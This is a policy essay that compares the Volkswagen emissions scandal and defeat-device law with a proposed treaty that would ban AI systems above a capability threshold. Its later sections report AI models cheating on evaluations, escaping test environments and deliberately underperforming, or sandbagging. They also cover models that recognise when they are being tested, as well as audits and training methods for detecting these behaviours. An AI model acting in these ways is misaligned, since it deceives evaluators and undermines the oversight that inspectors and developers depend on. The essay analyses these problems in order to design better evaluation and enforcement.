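The most innocent cause is a test cycle that doesn't represent normal driving. Real drivers accelerate harder than the NEDC required, climb hills, start the engine on cold mornings and use air conditioning. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a 2017 review that put the gap at 30 to 40%, confirmed that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment all have a large influence. In the 1990s, a committee of the European Parliament pointed out that most urban trips were shorter than 3 km, too short for the engine to get as warm as it did in the test. The committee predicted that manufacturers would design for the cycle, and that some cars would do very well in the test but pollute more than ordinary cars in the cold.

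Manufacturers could also lawfully use the procedure's tolerances to lower their results. Any test has to allow some variation, and a company may choose the most favourable value each time. It could run the NEDC at the warm end of the permitted range, where oil is thinner, and start with a fully charged battery so the engine did not have to recharge it. It could also declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the one the laboratory measured. Five advantages worth 3% each would together lower the official figure by about 14%, since 0.97^5 is about 0.86.

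The third cause is software that switches a car's emission controls to a cleaner setting when the car appears to be in a laboratory. A car with this software can pass every official test, but the results do not show how it behaves on the road.

These causes call for different remedies, so it matters how much each contributed. The unrepresentative test cycle explains why a gap existed but not why it grew, because the NEDC last changed in the 1990s. Driving habits and equipment changed somewhat, but hardly enough to quintuple the gap. Most of the growth must have come from manufacturers learning to fit their cars and test preparations more closely to the procedure. An earlier edition of the ICCT report supports this, finding that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model.

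### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

The discovery for NOx came from the United States, where limits were stricter than in Europe. The ICCT wanted to know how European diesels performed there. In their slides, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), engineers at West Virginia University, recall that the ICCT first approached them in November 2012. It asked them to test two cars with one kind of NOx treatment and one car with another. The university proposed work worth up to about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

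Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel cars with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples a car's exhaust as it drives, and drove them on several routes around Californian cities. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, mostly on highways. Two of the three also went through laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

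The two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit. The study covered only three cars, but a broken part could not explain the Volkswagens' road figures because the same cars had passed in the laboratory, and the BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

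In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen. Cockerill explains how Volkswagen's software worked. An engine can produce less NOx if it feeds some exhaust gas back into the cylinders, which lowers the temperature of combustion, but this recirculation also produces more soot and uses somewhat more fuel. A Volkswagen could start in a test mode with plenty of recirculation. The software compared the car's movements with the official test cycle, and when they stopped matching, typically after a few seconds, it switched to a road mode with less recirculation, in which the car would have failed the test. Another manufacturer reportedly used a cruder method and cut recirculation after 22 minutes, two minutes after the test would have ended.

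Other companies' diesels also exceeded emissions limits on the road. The ICCT (2014) had already collected measurements from 15 modern diesel cars on 97 trips, totaling more than 140 hours of driving, and found average NOx emissions of about seven times the Euro 6 limit. When the British transport department tested a range of models in 2016, it found no other software like Volkswagen's, yet many of the cars far exceeded the limits on the road. Several manufacturers were reducing exhaust recirculation depending on the air temperature, which they told the department prevented soot deposits in the cold. Engineers call the temperature range in which the emissions controls work fully a thermal window, and on many cars it was close to the range used in the test. Whether such a car was illegal depended on whether the law applied outside the laboratory.

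### Did the law apply "in normal use"?

Regulation 715/2007, which created the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards, combined numerical limits with broadly worded duties. Article 4 required manufacturers to show that their cars met the limits and to make sure that emissions were effectively limited under normal conditions of use. Article 5(1) required them to build cars that complied "in normal use". Article 5(2) banned defeat devices.

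Lawyers have fought over almost every part of the regulation's definition of a defeat device. The definition covers any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed, gear or anything else in order to change how the emission controls operate, and that makes those controls less effective in conditions that people may reasonably expect in normal use. A manufacturer may still use such a device if it needs one to protect the engine from damage or accident and for safe operation, if the device works only while the engine is starting, or if the approval test substantially includes the conditions in which the device works.

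Europe adopted the ban in 1998, 17 years before the Volkswagen scandal, with wording borrowed from American law. The member of the European Parliament who proposed it later said he had been thinking of American truck engines whose software recognised the test. So the legislators had foreseen this kind of cheating and banned it in general terms. Their mistake was to leave enforcement to authorities that mostly looked at results from the test cycle.

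In the English litigation, the two sides agreed that the numerical limits did not apply on the road, although the claimants reserved the right to argue otherwise if another court decided differently. A car that emitted 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on a motorway had therefore not broken the 180-milligram limit, so the owner had to show that a defeat device was responsible.

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on the definition in December 2020, in case C-693/18. The case arose from a French criminal investigation of an unnamed company, and Cockerill infers that the engine was the type involved in the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the cars emitted up to 3.6 times as much NOx as their approval values. An expert estimated that if recirculation had worked on the road as it did in the test, the cars would have produced about half as much NOx, but around 5% more carbon monoxide, unburned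 fuel and CO2.

The court held that software counts as an element of design and recirculation as an emission control. It also held that a device that detects the approval test in order to improve the car's results is a defeat device, even if the improvement occasionally happens in ordinary driving. The court limited the exception for engine protection to preventing sudden damage that creates a specific danger while someone is driving, because clogging and ageing are a foreseeable part of running an engine.

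Cockerill also summarises the later rulings, which extended this reasoning to cars that did not recognise the test. In 2022 the court considered a Volkswagen engine whose emissions controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. It held that this was a defeat device, and that a device which operates for most of the year in normal driving can't qualify for the exception, whatever it protects. In another case, about the software Volkswagen issued to repair the original cheat, it found that even a partial reduction, such as 15% less exhaust recirculation between −9 and 11°C, was enough to count as a defeat device. In 2023 the court held that buyers must have a right to compensation from manufacturers who were at fault, and in 2025 it applied this to devices installed by a software update.

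### The English trial

English judges must follow the 2020 ruling because it came days before the Brexit transition ended, but they need not follow the later ones. The trial, which began in October 2025, therefore reopened the question of what a defeat device is. It examined around 40 alleged devices in 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan.

Each side's reading had an unattractive result. The owners argued that emissions controls should work on the road much as they did in the test, at any temperature from −15 to 40°C, unless an exception applied. Cockerill observes that this reading would have made nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal. Some manufacturers argued that only true cheating software was prohibited, and others claimed so much room for engineering judgement that they could have done almost anything once a car had passed the test.

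On 10 July 2026 Cockerill decided mostly for the manufacturers. According to the official press summary, the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), she defined a defeat device as one that senses features of the test, including its boundaries, and has the purpose of making the emissions controls work better under test than outside it. Controls that merely work less well on the road do not meet this definition.

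Two devices met Cockerill's definition, and both show how it differs from a measure of pollution. Mercedes had software that adjusted the engine's coolant temperature. It worked under test conditions and ran on a timer slightly longer than the test cycle, yet engineers who switched it off found no material difference in NOx during the test. Some Peugeot-Citroën engines could split each main injection of fuel into two. The settings that triggered the split coincided with the fastest part of the cycle, and in road tests it ran for only one second. Cockerill accepted that this device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still held that it recognised the test. According to the claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), the two devices affected 3 of the 20 sample cars.

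In case a higher court preferred a broader definition, Cockerill also decided which conditions count as "normal". She chose temperatures from 3 to 30°C, altitudes up to about 600 metres and up to 95% of an engine's range of speed and torque. Several German courts have accepted −15 to 40°C under the same regulation. The evidence about weather was inconclusive. More than 85% of people in the EU live where the temperature falls to 3°C or below on over 35 days a year, which makes her lower limit look generous to manufacturers, but those figures include days when it was that cold only at four in the morning, when few people drive. Part of her reasoning was that the regulation was an early step and that the first on-road tests, years later, used the same temperature range.

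Proving that the controls worked less well was harder still. Results from two runs of the same laboratory test can differ by 10%. One car's recirculation rate varied between zero and around 45% within the test itself, so there was no single laboratory rate to compare with the rate on the road. Lawyers and experts proposed several comparisons, and Cockerill found serious problems with all of them. For example, some manufacturers wanted to switch off the suspected device and see whether the car still passed the official test. That would be pointless for a device that only operates at temperatures outside the test's range.

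The litigation supports Kaplow's point that standards are expensive to apply. The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages and the hearings lasted for months, yet the meaning of a definition that Europe adopted in 1998 is still unsettled. The claimants asked for permission to appeal, and *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (Clifford Chance, 2026) reported that Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën's owner were also considering appeals. In August the judge, Constable (2026, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*), kept the October trial on damages for Mercedes alone and recorded the claimants' view that the broader definition would have covered devices in 12 of the 20 cars. According to the High Court's summary, most of the individual allegations would have failed under either definition.

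### A better cycle and a test on the road

The EU's first fix was to make the laboratory test more demanding. The Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), phased in from September 2017, covers 23 km in half an hour, with a top speed of 131 km/h. Its sharpest acceleration is nearly twice that of the old test cycle. It also sets tighter limits on test temperature and adds a CO2 test at around 14°C.

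According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), ICCT researchers expected this to cut the CO2 gap roughly in half but warned that new loopholes could let it grow again. Both predictions have held up so far. A 2024 ICCT analysis of German drivers' records put the gap at about 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for cars from 2022. A better cycle reduces the error from unrepresentative driving, but manufacturers can learn to exploit a new procedure as they did the old one.

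The second fix was to measure NOx on the road. In the Real Driving Emissions test, a car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. The EU began these tests for monitoring in April 2016 and made them compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. The test has no fixed sequence of speeds, so software cannot recognise it by comparing the car's movements with one.

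The test still covers only set ranges of speed, temperature and altitude. A representative of the European manufacturers' association said it covered 92% of real driving conditions and left out the "outliers". A manufacturer that wanted to save money could weaken its emission controls outside those ranges, so the EU still needs the ban on defeat devices. Since 2016 the EU has also required manufacturers to tell the approval authority about their normal emission strategy, any other strategies that can replace it, and the conditions that trigger them.

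On-road testing also led to new disagreement about the limit. The European Commission set the on-road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. The first factor for NOx was 2.1, which raised the Euro 6 limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre to 168. The next was 1.5, which made it 120. Part of the increase allowed for portable instruments being less accurate than laboratory ones, and the rest gave manufacturers time to adapt.

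Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to relax a limit set by the Parliament and the member states. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside without deciding whether the factors were lawful, because the rule did not concern the cities directly enough for them to sue. Later regulations lowered the NOx factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1, so a new car may now emit only 10% more NOx on the road test than in the laboratory.

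### Meters in every car

For CO2, the EU has gone further and required manufacturers to install fuel meters in new cars. Tietge and colleagues had argued for official measurements of this kind, since a meter records every journey. A manufacturer cannot prepare a car for all of those journeys as it would for a twenty-minute test, and nobody has to decide which driving conditions count as normal.

In March 2024 the Commission published the first large set of meter readings, from cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more CO2 on the road than in the WLTP. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, emitted on average 3.5 times the official value.

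That discrepancy arises mainly because owners charged their cars much less often than the official formula for plug-in hybrids assumed, and has little to do with how the engine performs. The formula relies on an assumption about how much of the distance people drive on electricity. Improving the laboratory drive could not have corrected this error in predicting human behaviour. The EU began to lower the assumed electric share in 2025.

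The meters record fuel use, which gives a reliable figure for CO2 but none for NOx. The EU uses the readings to monitor the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but still judges a manufacturer's compliance with its CO2 target by the laboratory value.

### What the laboratory limits achieved

The old test still achieved something. The average official CO2 value of a new car fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding the gap that Tietge and colleagues measured gives road emissions of about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of 10%. Road emissions therefore fell by roughly a third as much as the official values. If the gap had stayed at its 2001 level of 8%, the average new car in 2017 would have emitted about 129 grams on the road. A constant error would therefore have done little harm to the policy, and most of the loss came from the error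 growing once the official values had legal consequences.

The NOx limits also had some effect, because manufacturers had to fit equipment that could meet them. After the scandal, all the lead manufacturers in the English case issued software updates that changed exhaust recirculation, generally to run at higher rates in a wider range of conditions. The laboratory tests had correctly measured what the equipment could do, but they could not show how much of that performance manufacturers would allow on the road, where more recirculation meant more soot and a car that was less attractive to drive.

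## Why an AI system's score and its ability can differ

An emissions laboratory measures what the law limits, though in conditions unlike those on the road. No instrument measures an ability so directly. A suite of AI research tasks records which tasks a system completed, and people then infer what else the system can do. Construct validity is the degree to which that inference is sound. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality.

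Under Clause A, which bans systems that score at least 50%, the negotiators who choose the tasks are responsible for construct validity. If they choose badly, the treaty will ban the wrong systems, no matter how carefully the inspectors run the test.

### What existing benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers support this inference for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and found 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine specialists then answered the same questions about each paper.

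Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

At least 27% of the benchmarks included tasks that their designers picked because the data were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Other benchmarks accidentally measure something extra. About a fifth require answers in a particular format, so a model may lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format.

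These percentages are rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A treaty body with a large budget could build better tests than most academic teams. But it would still need tasks that somebody can mark, and much of AI research, such as deciding which idea to pursue for the next six months, has no known correct answer to mark against.

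Comparisons with real work suggest that this omission matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two models with the highest values on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. The length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, when extrapolated from benchmarks, was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives those internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the benchmarks pointed to roughly nine hours and six hours.

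Naam's comparison is loose because the companies' staff and the benchmark makers used different tasks. But if he is even partly right, a test-based clause would ban some systems that are much less useful in a laboratory than their scores imply.

### Leaked answers, practice and cheating

A score can also exceed a system's ability if its training data contains test tasks or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. This can happen unintentionally, because developers gather much of that data from the web.

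*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on about 1,200 newly commissioned problems of the same style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Models that could more readily reproduce the GSM8K problems tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. An error of 8 points is more than twice the standard error of a 200-task suite.

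Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the damage as a formula. They write a task's power to tell systems apart as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the task has become to developers or models. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. A task of ideal difficulty with a z of 0.75 therefore keeps only a quarter of its power. Estimating z for a real test would be hard, since developers seldom publish their training data. Esposito and Zhang expect easy tasks to leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

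Developers can also raise a score without using any of the test's own tasks, by training a model on many others of the same kind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, also from 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared more than 50 models on two popular tests. They found that newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When they gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' advantage disappeared, which means that much of the apparent progress had come from practice on such questions.

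Practice makes a score misleading only to the extent that the tasks are unrepresentative of real work. A system that has practised on thousands of realistic research tasks may have become better at research, and a treaty meant to restrict automated research should count that improvement. If the system has only learned patterns specific to one test, its score has risen without it becoming more dangerous.

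Cheating during the test is a third way for a score to exceed ability. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In 2025 it found that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one suite of research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger suite of mostly software tasks. Models could see how they would be scored in the first suite, but usually not in the second.

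A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. The cheating made the model's time horizon hard to state, because the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and handled the attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had reached outside systems to help them cheat, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

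Clause A would need a rule for such cases. Suppose a system honestly solves 92 of the 200 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails the other 88. If the inspectors count the 20 as passes, the system scores 56% and is clearly illegal. If they count them as failures, it scores 46% and is probably lawful. If they drop the 20 tasks, it scores 92 out of 180, or 51%. None of these methods is right in every case, because the system may have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks honestly.

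### Poor preparation, deliberate failure and test recognition

A test score can also understate a model's ability, often because of how the testers ran the test. Elicitation is their effort to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. In a 2024 project called Naptime, Google's security researchers used a public test of whether models can find flaws in software. By giving models better tools, more room to reason and several attempts per task, they raised the best published score from 5% to 100% on one group of tasks and from 24% to 76% on a harder group. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts or from a newer version of the model, but a treaty inspector who had relied on the published scores would have concluded that such models could do little of this work.

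Unlike weak elicitation, which is a mistake, sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, chosen by either the developer or the model. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI, ran an experiment that closely resembles Clause A. They gave models multiplication problems and let them find a document about the consequences of the result. In one version, a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99% of the problems when the document gave it a reason to do well and 34% when the document gave it a reason to do badly. The experiment shows that a model can underperform in response to a threshold without being instructed to. It does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary testing, because the problems were easy and the document stated the consequences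 explicitly.

Even more simply, developers can train a system to hide an ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. The models still did well on harmless tests, and some could aim for a chosen score. A government that wanted its laboratory's system to score 45% on the treaty's suite might not have to lower its performance on everything else.

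Sandbagging is easier for a model that can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Those models are now old. The researchers also asked them directly, so the result shows that they could recognise tests but not whether they acted on it.

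For *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) at Amazon generated more than 1,000 scenarios in which a model might deceive a user, manipulate a safety test or undermine human control, and removed any wording that would reveal the scenario as a test. Among 11 models, the rate of risky behaviour ranged from 14% to 73%. Newer generations had much lower rates, and Kumarage and colleagues suggest that this may be because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. Newer models may also behave better. It is impossible to tell from the rates alone which explanation is right, and inspectors would have the same problem with any low score.

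### Systems that outgrow their tests

Saturation adds uncertainty in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best models had nearly saturated METR's tasks by March 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

If a treaty had set its limit at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 was lawful. A guard band as wide as the uncertainty interval around its score would cover more than three and a half doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Repeating the old tasks would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having too few long tasks.

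METR responded with harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are nonetheless getting harder to measure. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal, but the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. A treaty body could afford this, but the price rises with each generation of systems.

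Errors in the human times matter more for a legal limit than for a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 24 hours could become anything from about 10 to 55 hours. METR's data are therefore better for measuring how fast models are improving than for determining whether a model is above or below a fixed limit.

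The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a treaty with a 30-minute limit, a system could go from 3 minutes to the limit with little warning.

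Abilities that can't be checked against an answer key are even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at designing evaluations too, since METR rated the best recent designs as borderline above its bar, up from clearly below it a year earlier. However, there are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. This kind of judgement matters for a treaty on automated research because it may be what keeps human researchers necessary.

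Better scoring can postpone saturation. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of the apparent saturation came from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten systems differ in contest score but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. In a rerun of another benchmark, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the pass rate omits, such as speed. The Annex to Clause A uses pass or fail. Recording how well a system did each task would let inspectors see the system approach the limit, but would give the parties one more thing to negotiate.

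### The unequal weight of high and low scores

A carmaker and a developer under a ban both want a test result that looks like compliance. To get a low emissions figure, a car has to emit little during the test. Even Volkswagen's software had to run the emission controls properly for those twenty minutes, so the result proved that the car could be clean. An AI system can get the low score its developer needs by failing, which takes no extra equipment and proves nothing about what the system is capable of.

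Companies now compete for high scores, so evaluators mostly worry about inflated ones. Esposito and Zhang describe a score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random error and B is the validity of the benchmark. Competition for customers pushes ξ up, through practice and careless handling of leaked tasks. A ban pushes it down for any system near the limit, because its developer now gains from withholding effort. A better benchmark, with a higher B, shrinks the random error but leaves ξ where it was.

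A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A system that solves a hard and unfamiliar task under supervision has shown that it can. A system that fails may lack the ability or the right tools, or may not have tried. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the systems that inspectors test have the forbidden ability and the test normally classifies 95% of systems correctly. If half of the able systems deliberately underperform and score like the others, about a third of low scorers will have the ability. If instead half of the systems without the ability have seen the answers and score like able ones, about a third of high scorers will lack it.

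| | Chance that a high scorer has the ability | Chance that a low scorer has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbagging or leaks | 95% | 5% |
| Half of the able systems sandbag | 91% | 34% |
| Half of the others have seen the answers | 66% | 9% |

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a low score almost useless as reassurance but hardly affects the meaning of a high score. Leaked test questions have the reverse effect, to exactly the same degree. The claim that low scores are weaker evidence than high ones therefore doesn't follow from the arithmetic. It depends on whether sandbagging is more likely than leaks under a ban, and on which problem inspectors can correct.

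Given developers' incentives, sandbagging would probably be a larger problem than leaked test tasks. A developer near the limit has good reason to keep the tasks out of its training data, since an undeserved high score could get its product banned. Tasks could still leak by accident, or a hostile government could publish them so that its rivals' next models would score too high. But a false high score is fairly easy to correct, because the developer can ask for a retest on fresh tasks, like the one Hugh Zhang and colleagues ran for arithmetic. The developer will want any drop in the score to match what an honest system would show, so inspectors should watch for sandbagging in the retest as well.

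Fresh tasks may not help an inspector who suspects a falsely low score, because a system that is still sandbagging will score low on those too. The developer also has no reason to look for the cause. The inspector's best clue may come from outside the test. If a company tells customers its system can run experiments for a week, but the system scores 30% on the treaty's test suite, the company should explain the discrepancy.

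The claim holds only if the test suite has stayed secret. If the suite is public, a high score is weak evidence of ability until the system repeats it on new tasks, and a low score is still subject to all the other doubts.

### How far safeguards narrow the gap

Defenders of test-based clauses can reply that the treaty should require secret tasks, independent testers and serious elicitation. There is fairly good evidence that secret tasks reduce score inflation. New arithmetic problems exposed memorisation, and o3 cheated far less on tasks where it could not see the scoring. The two METR suites differ in other ways, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference in cheating. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a stock of protected tasks that experts constantly renew, and publishing the procedures for writing and marking them so that outsiders can check the process without seeing the questions.

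Keeping test questions secret is much less effective against deliberately low scores. It stops a developer from training a system to fail on particular tasks, but a system that can recognise tests in general can fail on purpose without knowing the questions beforehand. Tasks copied closely from customers' everyday work might help, because a system that failed at those would also have to fail at customers' real work.

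Independent testers have found problems that a score alone would not have revealed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises the organisation's tests of GPT-5. METR used another AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist about whether anything might make the results misleading. This method depends on the developer's cooperation and on reasoning that testers can read and that honestly reflects how the model reached its answer.

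Developers have limited that cooperation. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without its usual safeguards, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted evidence. A treaty could give inspectors stronger rights of access, but the inspectors would have to convince rival governments, which would want to see the evidence that the developer most wanted to keep secret.

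The most direct test of whether outsiders can detect sandbagging is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Looking only at the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internal workings were more promising but produced false alarms.

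Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring the sandbagging models back to full performance. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that password-locked models often recovered their hidden abilities after training on a few good examples. These results are the best evidence that required elicitation narrows the gap between score and ability, and they suggest that inspectors should have the right to train a copy of any system they test.

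This method has two difficulties. In the auditing game, the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. The method also requires someone who can produce a correct example. Greenblatt and colleagues found elicitation less reliable without good demonstrations, and warned that these may be lacking when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its testers. Enforcing a ban on systems that outperform the best researchers would therefore require demonstrations that those researchers may be unable to give.

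## Defining the threshold as an ability

Clause B bans any system "able to do" the kind of work that the tasks in its Annex represent. No score is decisive under this clause, but someone still has to define "able to". A system might succeed only once in a thousand attempts, only after some extra training, or only with an expert's guidance, and the wording doesn't make clear whether any of these systems is banned. Philosophers have long asked similar questions about what objects and people can do, and some of their answers can help a drafter.

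### What "able to" means

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns how a thing would behave in certain circumstances. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. But a glass in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, even though it would survive a blow. Philosophers say the wrapping masks the disposition.

An ability resembles a disposition such as fragility, except that an attempt triggers it rather than a blow. According to the conditional analysis, which goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, a person can do something if, were she to try, she would do it. A single attempt seldom shows whether someone has an ability. People sometimes fail despite having it, like J. L. Austin's golfer who misses a short putt he could have holed, or succeed without it, like Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts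 player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime.

Abilities can also be general or specific. A pianist in a room without a piano has the general ability to play but not the specific ability to play there and then. Similarly, a model with the general ability to break into a power company can't do so from a computer with no internet connection. Connecting it would take minutes, so a treaty meant to prevent such attacks has to cover the general ability.

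Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. For them, the model is only the weights and the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights). They treat the prompt, the tools and the method of picking each word of the output as background conditions, which an evaluator may vary. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the relevant tasks when it "tries".

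A model's output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at that task. The model need not want anything to try in this sense. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for an attempt by changing the question and seeing what happens to the answer. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model following an earlier instruction to answer 57 to every question would still answer 57 after the number changed. Changing the question can also reveal memorised answers, because a model that relies on them does badly on questions it has not seen.

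On this account, a failure counts against an ability only if the model was attempting the task, so the evaluator discards outputs where it wasn't. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly changes what the model attempts and leaves the capability in place, since a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining can bring the behavior back. Similarly, a product with a perfect output filter would lack the ability, but the model inside would still have it. Clause B must therefore specify whether "system" means the model or the product. If it means the product, a developer can comply by adding a filter that a thief could remove.

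The account also rules out defining an ability by a benchmark. Harding and Sharadin expect that some capabilities will never have a good benchmark. People understand scientific discovery too poorly to specify in advance what would count as success, and testing whether a model can design a new pathogen may itself be dangerous. For such abilities, Clause A might never have an adequate Annex.

The practical check for attempts is weaker than the definition because a model can sandbag without failing it. For example, a model could work out each sum correctly and then add one. Its answers would change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, so the check would treat them as honest attempts and count every one as a failure. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always show what an output was aimed at, and suggest examining the model's internal workings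 as well. An inspector free to discard failures as non-attempts could also find an ability almost anywhere. They want evaluators to fix the check in advance, and advise caution about any model that attempts only a narrow range of the tasks. Treaty inspectors would need to follow both rules, or the accused state could reasonably reject their finding.

### One success in a thousand

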